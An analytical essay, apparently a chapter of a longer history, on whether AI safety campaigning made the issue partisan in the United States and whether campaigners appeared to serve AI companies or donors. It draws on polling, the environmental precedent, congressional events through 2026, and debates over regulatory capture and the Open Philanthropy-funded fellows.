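Campaigners in Washington needed support from both parties. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Karol (2018) notes in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* that few major laws pass on one party's votes alone. Some members of the safety community feared that campaigning would lead one party to oppose AI safety because the other supported it, and that any rule campaigners won would then last only until the next change of government.

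### How an issue becomes partisan

According to the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, a few committees, agencies and interest groups usually handle an issue in technical terms, and policy changes in small steps. In their account, a disaster, a scandal, a new moral story in the press or a social movement can push the issue into open conflict between the parties, where policy changes suddenly and for ideological reasons.

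A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum later applied this account to AI, using gun control as the example. Before the 1980s, policymakers and experts mostly discussed gun control as a way to prevent crime. In 1977 a revolt at the National Rifle Association's convention in Cincinnati shifted the group's focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. State gun laws then diverged. Some states let people carry guns without a permit, while others passed red-flag laws, which let courts take guns from people they consider dangerous. Supporters of both parties still agree on a few limits, such as barring people under domestic violence restraining orders from buying guns. The writer expected AI safety to keep a similar core of shared support, so the harm from partisan conflict would depend on how much beyond that core was needed for survival.

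The example of gun control is a poor argument for keeping quiet, though, because by the writer's own account opponents of regulation made the issue partisan. Supporters could hardly have prevented that by saying less.

Partisan conflict does the most damage to protections that have to last. A rule that both parties accept isn't at risk when the presidency changes hands. But if a rule survives only while one party holds the presidency, and each party has an even chance of winning each election, the rule has a 50 percent chance of surviving one election and a 12.5 percent chance (0.5³) of surviving three.

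### The environmental precedent

People in the safety community worried most about repeating the history of environmentalism, which Heninger (2024) studied for AI Impacts in *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*. In 1990, more than 70 percent of each party's supporters wanted the government to spend more on the environment. Over the next 20 years, support barely changed among Democrats but fell sharply among Republicans. The gap between the parties on whether global warming would seriously threaten their way of life grew from 15 points in 1997 to more than 50 in 2021.

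A 2021 survey of 17 rich countries found no significant left-right gap on climate in seven of them, and the American gap was almost twice as large as any other. France and South Korea are about as politically divided overall as the United States, but hardly divided over the environment. Heninger concluded that the American split was avoidable and that individual decisions had caused it.

According to *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a research summary, climate scientists and environmentalists sought Democratic allies in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who would still have listened. Several flawed attempts at legislation in the 1990s then gave fossil fuel companies an opportunity to ally with Republican politicians.

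The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 by how often they vote its way. Karol found that most members had mixed records in 1969 and 1970, but by 2015 and 2016 most were close to one end of the scale. In 2017, Republican senators averaged 1 percent and Democratic senators 93 percent, and 46 Republicans scored zero, according to Eos' *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans*. Democrats' scores have stayed high, and 118 Democrats got a perfect score for 2025, according to Cama (2026) in *Greens look to midterms with congressional scorecard*.

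These scores make Heninger's explanation less certain. Democrats scored higher from the beginning, and a member's party mattered increasingly from the late 1970s. Karol considered Ronald Reagan, who sided with Western opponents of land regulation, the key figure. Politicians therefore began to divide a decade or more before voters did, and part of that division came before the choices Heninger blames. Karol also found that senators from the same state but different parties disagreed about as much as the Senate as a whole. Since each pair answered to the same voters, the parties' changing geography cannot explain most of the split.

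*A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* also raised the possibility that a broader Republican distrust of science and universities had contributed, and that some of the environmentalists' failed moves had been sensible gambles.

The harms of the split are easier to see than its causes. Congress passed most of its major environmental laws between the 1960s and the 1980s. In the 1970s and 1980s the Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties, but it refused to ratify four that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Presidents then joined and left climate agreements as the parties alternated in power. This is a bad precedent for anyone who wants a treaty to halt AI, since ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

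### What people said in 2023

In 2023, people mostly mentioned the fear of losing one party's support only in passing. One forum reader joked in response to an April poll that there was still time to polarize the issue. Belrose predicted in September that the question of when to end a pause would become part of the culture war. Elmore worried that Trump might adopt her slogan, but she supported the campaign. The detailed warnings came in 2024 or later, and some of their writers already knew that Trump had cancelled Biden's executive order.

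In a related objection on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2023, Stephen Clare argued that a pause was bad politics even if it was good policy. He compared pause campaigners with people who oppose new housing near their homes, who rarely say they are against housing and instead ask for homes that are affordable, attractive and harmless to wildlife. England's most effective anti-building group calls itself the Campaign to Protect Rural England, and its work in the 1940s helped to shape a planning system that still restricts construction.

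Clare thought these opponents were wrong about housing but that AI campaigners should copy their tactics. Campaigners could ask for independent audits, ethics reviews, public reports on risk, and compensation for people who lose work to automation. Companies would have to prove that a powerful new model was safe before releasing it. He thought these demands would win support more easily than a halt and were closer to the safe progress that most people who worried about AI wanted.

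Commenters doubted the comparison. One pointed out that successful campaigns against genetically modified crops, nuclear power and experiments in cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight had openly named what they opposed. Another noted that house builders are much weaker than AI companies and that no country fears losing a housing race to China, so AI might need a more radical message. Others thought Clare's demands amounted to a pause anyway, because nobody knew how to prove that an advanced model was safe.

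The nuclear example supports Clare as well as his critics. Protesters called for an end to nuclear power, but American regulators held the industry back largely by imposing stricter requirements, which is roughly the method Clare recommended.

Polling gave him only modest support. In the 2023 survey that had put support for a pause at 51 percent, 70 percent of Americans wanted a regulator for AI like the one for food and drugs. Democrats were keener on this milder request than other people were, while support for a pause did not vary by political identity. The researchers suggested that people may have imagined companies pausing voluntarily, which would not require trust in government.

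### Leicht's case against a mass movement

By 2026 a version of the pause had reached Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two of the best-known politicians on the American left, introduced a bill to stop data centre construction and restrict chip exports. A week later Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argued in *Press Play To Continue* that people who feared a catastrophe should oppose such a pause, even if they were right about the danger. He had already argued in 2025 against building a popular safety movement.

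Pause campaigners were encouraged when the Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed sympathy with the concerns behind the bill, but Leicht was not. He called an alliance between the populist left and the populist right a "horseshoe", because the two ends of the political spectrum come close together. Sanders and Hawley had also agreed about capping interest on credit cards, and little had come of it. Moderates distrust ideas that come from both extremes, and Leicht wrote that such alliances rarely win 60 votes in the Senate.

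Leicht also thought the bill let moderates easily show they were not against technology, by condemning it. Democratic senators including Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected its premise within hours, using words such as "idiocy". Leicht doubted that a radical demand would help milder ones in this case, because no moderate politician was offering a milder version.

Leicht expected success to be worse than failure. Most of the alliance cared about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and they had more voters behind them than the people worried about extinction did. Leicht therefore expected safety advocates to lose in negotiations the details that mattered most to them, such as limits on what companies develop internally. Politicians would also want a victory before the presidential primaries. They would pass an American moratorium and leave the treaty for later, and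 AI development would move to countries where American voters had no influence. In 2023, Belrose had given a similar warning about partial pauses.

Leicht preferred to start with rules on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers. Governments would then build a well-supervised market of independent auditors and pass narrow laws to address the problems the auditors found.

His warning about allies is persuasive, because a coalition's largest members usually decide what it asks for. He had less evidence that such a coalition must fail. Populists from both parties had already helped defeat a ban on state AI laws. Leicht acknowledged this but replied that people with different aims can block a bill more easily than agree on one. He also gave little weight to the chance that a serious accident would change what moderates were willing to support.

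### Whether advocates could have prevented it

Some people thought the safety community had little control over whether AI became partisan. In a 2026 forum exchange, one participant complained that AI governance groups had allied themselves with the Democrats and alienated Trump's supporters. Another replied that AI safety would probably become partisan by 2028 whatever the community did, because more voters would care about AI, and most prominent issues in American politics split along party lines.

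This second participant concluded that advocates should keep AI out of the headlines for as long as they could and get laws passed while few people were watching. The participant mentioned the FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, as evidence that this could work.

If public attention makes an issue partisan, campaigners may have brought the conflict on sooner, even if they could not have prevented it. But AI companies draw far more attention to AI than campaigners do, and the public would have noticed ChatGPT even if campaigners had kept quiet.

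In 2025, Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy discussed the same problem with a critic, who said the damage was already done. According to the critic, advocates had taken technical proposals to the people in power, who happened to be Biden's officials, and Republicans had turned against a previously neutral cause because Biden adopted some of the proposals.

Green-Lowe answered that the Republican staff he met were waiting to learn what the Trump administration thought and were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk. He blamed colleagues who had ignored his advice to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, which would have ruled out endorsing any executive order. He also thought that Biden's order had achieved little, since a company could report that its model seemed risky and then release it anyway, and that bypassing Congress had made later laws harder to pass.

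The critic conceded that Green-Lowe might be right about the order, but defended the reasoning behind it, saying that Congress had seemed unlikely to act soon and that a company that must report bad results has a strong reason to reduce them. Green-Lowe replied that his main point was that "bipartisan advocacy is harmless", so fear of a backlash could not justify doing nothing.

"Harmless" is too strong a word for a bill with sponsors from both parties, because the bill still makes AI more prominent, which the participants in the 2026 exchange saw as a risk in itself. Green-Lowe's rule is also hard to stick to, since his own group published its 2024 bill before it had a sponsor from either party. But he was right that an executive order was a fragile way to get a protection that people hoped would last.

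### What the polls show

The public was not divided by party when the campaign began. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter "citing fears", and asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In this version of the question 69 percent supported a pause and 13 percent opposed it, though hearing about the leaders' fears first probably raised support. *New survey*, a LessWrong post about the results, reported no meaningful party difference in concern that AI would end the human race.

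In August, Republicans and Democrats still agreed about the danger, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). They differed somewhat over the remedy. Governing (2023) reported that 39 percent of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats expected government regulation of AI to go too far. Yet the campaign's first year did not drive away the Republicans in a survey of American local officials. Their support for regulating AI rose from 43 percent in 2022 to 68 percent in 2023, a larger increase than among Democrats.

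The best evidence of change comes from a repeated Pew Research Center question about whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in 2025. Republicans had been the more worried party, but the share of Republicans who were more concerned fell by nine points after 2023.

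By autumn 2026, Democrats were clearly more worried. The later figures in the table come from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters; YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026); Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026); Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); and Millman's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026).

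| Date | Source | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | WIOD | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% | 78% | −3 |
| 2023 | Anderson and Bishop | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| June 2025 | Anderson and Bishop | The same | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| September 2026 | *Trump and AI* | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | +7 |
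| September 2026 | YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| September 2026 | Labow | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | +22 |
| October 2026 | Navigator Research | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| October 2026 | Millman | The government does too little to regulate AI | 86% | 68% | +18 |

Only the Pew question repeats across rows, so the other gaps do not form a trend. The Pew gap moved by 14 points in two years, nine of them because Republicans became less worried. The last question in the table may overstate the division over AI itself, since Democrats have reasons besides AI to fault a government led by Trump.

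Majorities of Republicans still wanted stricter rules. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent of all Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Thirty percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Labow found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority.

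The parties disagreed more about how to deal with other countries. In a May 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans put protecting the public first. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI rules, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) described a September poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split over whether to slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely to want to stay ahead of countries such as China. Campaigners for a treaty therefore face more partisan resistance than campaigners for safety tests do.

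Neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the midterm elections. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic lead. Labow found that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither.

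### Washington from 2025 to 2026

Politicians split along party lines before voters did. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. At an AI summit in Paris the next month, Vice President JD Vance criticised the focus on safety.

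Yet Republicans also helped defeat the industry's biggest request in Congress. Their 2025 tax and spending bill included a ten-year bar on state laws regulating AI. States that passed such laws would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure, as Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) explained in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed the plan, but Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, turned against it because it would override Tennessee's protections for musicians and children. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

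The vote made the senators look more united than they were, because many Republicans abandoned the provision only once it was certain to lose. In December 2025 Trump tried to get part of the same result without Congress by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. *Poll* (2026), a news report from May, described Republicans as divided over his AI agenda. Many Democrats preferred to wait until after the midterms to advance AI legislation, since they might then control Congress. A party that expects to write the law soon has less reason to compromise, even when it agrees with the other side about the problem.

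Some proposals from the left also moved further from what Republicans were likely to accept. In June, Sanders promoted a plan to give the public a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies through a national investment fund (Cervantes, 2026, *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*). The plan could appeal to both voters worried about extinction and voters angry about inequality, but it invites the parties' old argument over public ownership.

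The administration then changed course. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. So Republican opposition to Biden's order had not become opposition to every safety measure. But the next president could drop a voluntary accord as easily as an executive order.

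AI was a prominent issue in the November midterms. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), described candidates of both parties campaigning on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, had founded a rival to Leading the Future, the industry's network of political funds. The rival supported safety rules and had a separate fund for each party.

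Democrats won both houses by wide margins. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Industry groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. These results are weak evidence that voters rewarded safety, because each group chose which races to enter and a national swing to the Democrats affected every race. Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it.

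### What caused the division

The timing suggests that the safety community's public campaign was not the main reason Democrats became more worried about AI than Republicans. Campaigners made their most dramatic demands in the spring of 2023, when Republicans were at least as worried as Democrats. That changed only after Trump returned to office with the support of several technology executives.

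Opinions of AI companies changed in the same direction. In a reputation survey by Axios (2026) and the Harris Poll, Republicans rated OpenAI one point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic's gap was only one point, although it is the leading company most closely associated with safety and had recently angered the administration by refusing to lift limits on military use. If an association with safety were enough to repel Republicans, Anthropic's gap should have been larger. The comparison is imperfect because many people who rate a company know little about its views.

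Democrats were also more worried about jobs. In the same survey, 40 percent of them expected AI to harm their careers and wages, compared with 32 percent of Republicans. Axios also mentioned data centres and energy costs, and suggested that Trump's enthusiasm was reassuring some of his supporters. The survey did not test whether any of these factors caused the change, but they all fit it better than a 2023 letter about extinction does.

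AI industry money has not yet favored one party, as fossil fuel money came to do in environmental politics. Leading the Future supported friendly candidates from both parties, and its spending mainly set the industry's supporters and critics within each party against each other. That spending could still become partisan if Democrats and Republicans continue to move apart on AI.

The advocates' own conduct mattered most in the case of Biden's order. By relying on one administration, they made it easy for the next one to treat their proposals as Biden's. Other groups share the responsibility, because the order also covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, subjects those groups had pressed for and many Republicans disliked more than safety tests. The advocates got their part of the order by quietly advising officials, so the episode counts against working privately with officials,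 the approach that critics of public campaigning had preferred.

### Outreach to conservatives

Advocates responded by looking for conservative allies and for language that both parties could accept. The forum writer who discussed gun control advised them to use plain words, invite speakers from both sides, and avoid letting AI safety become identified with any one group. The writer thought many people saw research on bias and other AI ethics topics as left-wing, and wanted the safety community neither to ally with that field nor to oppose it. In 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh had advised closer cooperation with ethics researchers. Both pieces of advice were reasonable, but an alliance that helped with regulators in 2023 could make it harder to win over Republicans in 2025.

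Careful wording can only partly keep a campaign from seeming partisan. In 2023, a commenter on Clare's post warned that people hear "injustice" as left-wing and "freedom" as right-wing, and that even mentioning children can sound conservative. The commenter thought "this technology is dangerous" might appeal more widely. The Future of Life Institute relied more on its choice of signatories, and both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed its 2025 statement.

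The psychologist Geoffrey Miller went further in a September 2025 speech at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registrants and several senators and senior officials among its speakers. Miller, a conservative, thought the safety community leaned left and was ignoring potential allies while Republicans controlled the government. Because many listeners find extinction too speculative, he spent most of his talk on what superintelligence would ruin even if everyone survived, including work, marriage and religion. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take Americans' jobs and never assimilate, and he accused the industry of wanting to build a "sand-god". He called for an immediate worldwide halt and wanted people to treat developers as traitors.

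Miller reported that his talk drew many good questions and that he later did interviews with conservative media. This shows his audience was interested, but he had no measure of whether anyone changed their mind. One forum reader who was sceptical about extinction was still glad he had given the talk. The reader objected to his claim that people who know more about AI are more afraid of it, arguing that thousands of people who build AI are not afraid.

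The talk drew more controversy on LessWrong. To win over the room, Miller attacked "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist" values, which many AI researchers and most of the safety community's Democratic allies would hear as an attack on themselves. A campaigner can tell each party that AI threatens what it cares about, but the other party will hear those speeches too.

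## The objection that campaigners would look like a front for companies or donors

Critics of the advocacy turn also questioned the campaigners' motives. Some said that talk of extinction helped the leading AI companies win rules that would shut out smaller rivals. Others said that a few rich donors were buying influence in government by funding the people who advised on AI. Politicians and journalists often combined these accusations, but they need different evidence, because the policies that donors fund are not necessarily the ones that benefit companies.

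### The accusation that extinction talk served the companies

The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made the case against the companies in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on 30 May, the same day as the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. They accepted that recent progress might have made extinction more likely, but thought the greatest risks had usually come from people who used a technology to gather power and wealth. In their view, the executives who had signed the statement were in the best position to do this, and the regulations those executives had asked for "would further cement their power".

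Lazar and colleagues also questioned whether the signatories meant what they said. They argued that executives who believed current systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If the executives thought the danger was distant, the harms AI was already causing should come first. This was a fair challenge to the executives, though they could have answered that a less careful rival would carry on. It was weaker against the campaigners, since Yudkowsky had demanded a shutdown two months earlier.

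Licensing can protect large companies because much of its cost is fixed. If a licence cost $10 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork, a company with $1 billion in revenue would spend 1 percent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. A group that gives its models away might have no revenue to cover the cost. Altman had recommended licensing to the Senate two weeks before the essay appeared.

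In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied an old economists' phrase, "bootleggers and Baptists", to the AI debate. During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers got rich from it. On this view, the safety community could be sincere and still serve the companies' interests without coordinating with them, so evidence of its sincerity does not answer the accusation.

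The accusation spread that autumn, around the time of the British summit at Bletchley Park. Yann LeCun of Meta said that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were trying to capture regulation of their industry. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's main AI research team, said that large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. Both men signed a statement from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, defending openness as a way to make AI safer. Both also had interests of their own, since Meta gave its models away and Ng invested in AI start-ups.

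LeCun and Ng wanted to protect open models from new rules. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, instead wanted rules that the largest companies had not shaped. The institute's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited but Meaningful Progress* quotes her as saying that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation". She feared that if industry set the tone, even regulation would entrench the biggest firms.

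### The donor-funded fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for *Fortune* in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main deputies on AI legislation each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing, also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay people who work temporarily in government.

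Politico's sources feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from immediate rules that would restrict technology companies. This differs from the complaint that campaigners wanted too many rules, though large companies would benefit in either case.

Most of the criticism concerned the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had set up and first funded. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied the next month in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon gave its fellows about ten weeks of part-time training in policymaking. Fellows and host offices then chose each other, and Horizon paid the fellows for a year or two. Zwetsloot said Horizon took no positions on policy, left the fellows' work to them and their hosts, and refused money from anyone who seemed to want a particular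 policy outcome. When asked about fellows from AI companies, he said some former employees were quite critical of those companies.

Zwetsloot's answer addresses the suspicion that donors instructed the fellows, but it is a weaker response to concerns about selection. A donor who wants more attention to catastrophic risk can fund a programme that attracts people who already worry about it, without giving them any instructions.

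Within days of Politico's report, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several recently founded groups, most of them linked to effective altruism. Some wanted limits on advanced models, and some wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China. Matsakis thought lawmakers also needed to hear from people outside this "bubble".

Congress was also paying attention to funding by then. In a December 2023 letter, six leaders of the House science committee, three from each party, urged the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the new AI Safety Institute, to take care in funding safety research, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, from the office of Valerie Foushee (2023), one of the six.

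The same month, Politico reported that staff at the RAND Corporation, a large think tank with Open Philanthropy funding, had helped write Biden's executive order. Senator Ted Cruz raised this in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, on 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz argued that the order protected established AI companies and that RAND had close ties to them. He noted that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress shortly before. RAND's spokesperson had said that it provided initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that it provided "substantial" written drafts.

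The overlap supports Cruz's claim that RAND had influence, but it does not show that RAND acted for the companies. Campaigners had been asking for the tracking of very large training runs since the March letter. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, when most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. He listed Matheny as a trustee of Anthropic, but Anthropic has said that Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

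### Ties that made the accusations believable

Even without those mistakes, Cruz could point to many real connections. The table draws on his letter, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, a disclosure by Karnofsky, and the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

| Person or organisation | Role in funding or policy | Tie to an AI company |
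|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Funded Horizon and RAND's work on AI | Committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Main source of Open Philanthropy's money, with Tuna | Major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder of Open Philanthropy | Married to Anthropic's president, with a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her |
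| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND and member of Horizon's board | Trustee of Anthropic until December 2023 |
| Tasha McCauley | Adjunct researcher at RAND | Member of OpenAI's board until November 2023 |

These ties vary in seriousness. OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017, so Open Philanthropy gave it a grant and received no shares. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic was an ordinary investment, and government policy could raise or lower its value. Matheny's position gave him authority over a company that his think tank's advice might affect.

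Karnofsky disclosed his conflict of interest at the top of his October 2023 post on pausing. In the post, he preferred company commitments to a campaign for an immediate halt. Greg Colbourn, a reader who supported a pause, found Karnofsky's view of the danger very close to his own and wondered how much the conflict of interest explained their different conclusions. Colbourn could raise the question because Karnofsky had been open, but nobody can know what Karnofsky would have thought without the connection. Colbourn also complained that Karnofsky and his foundation had been surprisingly quiet since GPT-4 came out, given how much money they directed.

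A commenter on the forum post *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* wrote that the community's conflicts of interest "literally could not run deeper", noting that it depended largely on money from one of Facebook's founders.

### Warnings from inside the safety community

Few people in the community warned publicly in 2023 that campaigners would look like a front for companies or donors, and most of those who did were worried about the community's reputation or independence. In early 2023 a reader of Akash's post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* wrote that effective altruists might have to set aside their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry". One of the stories that 1a3orn published in July ended in regulatory capture.

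The clearest warning about donor influence came in a LessWrong discussion that autumn. One participant feared a "McCarthy-esque immune reaction" once officials noticed how much power a small, intense group with a shared ideology had gained in the American and British governments. The participant thought officials would suspect everyone because they would not know who belonged to the group.

Soon afterwards, on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Some of the directors who voted to remove him had ties to effective altruism. The participant gave a 20 to 25 percent chance that these directors had been trying to take control of OpenAI, perhaps to bring it closer to Anthropic. Former directors later said they had acted because Altman misled them. But if someone inside the community found a takeover that plausible, outsiders had little reason to dismiss the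 idea.

By 2024 the argument had turned to how capture could make AI more dangerous. Commenting on *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024), a LessWrong post of 22 April, Richard Ngo said he had seen little writing on this from people who wanted regulation to prevent extinction. Orpheus16 replied that nearly all the policy people he regularly spoke to had thought about it, at least enough to name the obvious dangers. Ngo accepted this, but said he meant papers, posts or talks that went beyond "cursory brainstorming".

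Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, was surprised. He remembered telling Ngo several times over the previous two years that capture might be the most likely outcome, and said this prospect had made him question whether their work was helping. He thought governments were drifting towards rules based on tests and safeguards, which the biggest companies might shape to restrain everyone but themselves. He had left OpenAI partly because this disillusioned him.

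Kokotajlo's reply partly supports Ngo, because private conversations do not help legislators write a law that resists capture. But unlike many critics of the campaign, he thought a pause would be harder to corrupt than a more complicated rule, though he did not expect a pause to happen. Without a pause, he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems could do, so that nobody could run a secret project. If he was right, fear of capture is a reason to prefer simple demands, including some that colleagues considered too radical.

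### Which companies gained

The best test of the capture accusation is how companies responded when governments proposed binding rules. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a LessWrong article, advised readers to be as sceptical of companies that oppose regulation as of those that ask for it, since a firm can allege capture to avoid a rule that would cost it money. It also suggested checking what people had said before they had a financial interest. By that test Altman's fear of AI looks sincere, because he had called superhuman AI a grave threat before OpenAI existed.

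Altman's support for licensing looks less firm. A commenter quoted in the article pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to keep its GPT models out of the "high risk" category, which carries strict duties. OpenAI later opposed SB 1047, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. If OpenAI had planned to use licences to keep out competitors, it gave up that plan early.

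Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) offered another explanation, that companies can propose sweeping policies because they know the ideas probably won't be adopted, and can later say they warned Washington. That would make Altman's 2023 testimony mainly useful for public relations. It also means one speech in favour of regulation is poor evidence of what a company wants.

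Most of the duties in the laws that did pass, SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups below that line avoid most of the fixed costs that made licensing look like a barrier to competition. The heaviest burden falls on the companies that critics expected to benefit.

ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported that 460 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up more than 190 percent from the year before. Lawmakers and lobbyists judged the industry's lobbying a success because no bill to regulate AI was moving. Regulatory capture can also consist of firms preventing any rules from being made.

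Andreessen had accused others of using regulation to protect their profits, but by 2025 his firm was funding the Leading the Future network to prevent regulation. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* traced the network's tactics and some of its staff to the cryptocurrency industry's earlier campaign in Washington.

Anthropic is a harder case, because it supported some binding rules, including SB 53. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused it of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". The news report *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* noted that a sophisticated strategy would probably not have made an enemy of the federal government.

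Export controls on advanced chips give the accusation its best support. The Washington Examiner described how Matheny, then in the Biden White House, hired Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Buchanan helped design the controls, which restricted sales of the best chips to China. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them. The controls held back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, and Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic.

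Yet OpenAI, Google and Meta could still buy the chips, so Anthropic gained no advantage over its main American competitors. The first major controls date from October 2022, before the public campaign began. Many officials with no link to the safety community supported them to keep the technology from China's military. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior staff. According to the same documents, the federal government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary, so no donor was paying him to write policy.

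There is little evidence so far for the 2023 claim that fear of extinction would lead to a licensing regime that protected the leading companies from competitors. OpenAI's 2026 plan for a national law is closer to what critics feared because it would stop states from adding stricter rules, though even this would protect the company from regulation rather than competition.

### Whether the donors bought influence

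The donors gained access by funding sympathetic experts in offices that were writing AI policy. People they funded also worked on an executive order. Without that money, some of those offices would have had no one who understood the technology, or would have relied more on the companies. Zwetsloot argued that the government struggled to govern AI partly because it lacked independent experts.

The sums were small by Washington's standards. Most Horizon fellows earned $105,000, so a dozen salaries would cost about $1.3 million a year. According to Lazzaro, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, more than 50 times as much. The comparison slightly understates the donors' relative influence, because the companies lobbied on many subjects besides AI and a fellow who drafts a senator's bill may have more influence than a lobbyist who asks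 for a meeting.

The results were modest. Blumenthal proposed licensing while he had a donor-funded fellow, but Congress never passed it, and Trump revoked the executive order. Nobody has shown that a donor told a fellow what to recommend. The Washington Examiner, which was critical of the arrangement, acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, but added that this still gives the preferences of the rich more weight in policy. That objection is reasonable on democratic grounds, and it would hold even if every fellow gave excellent advice.

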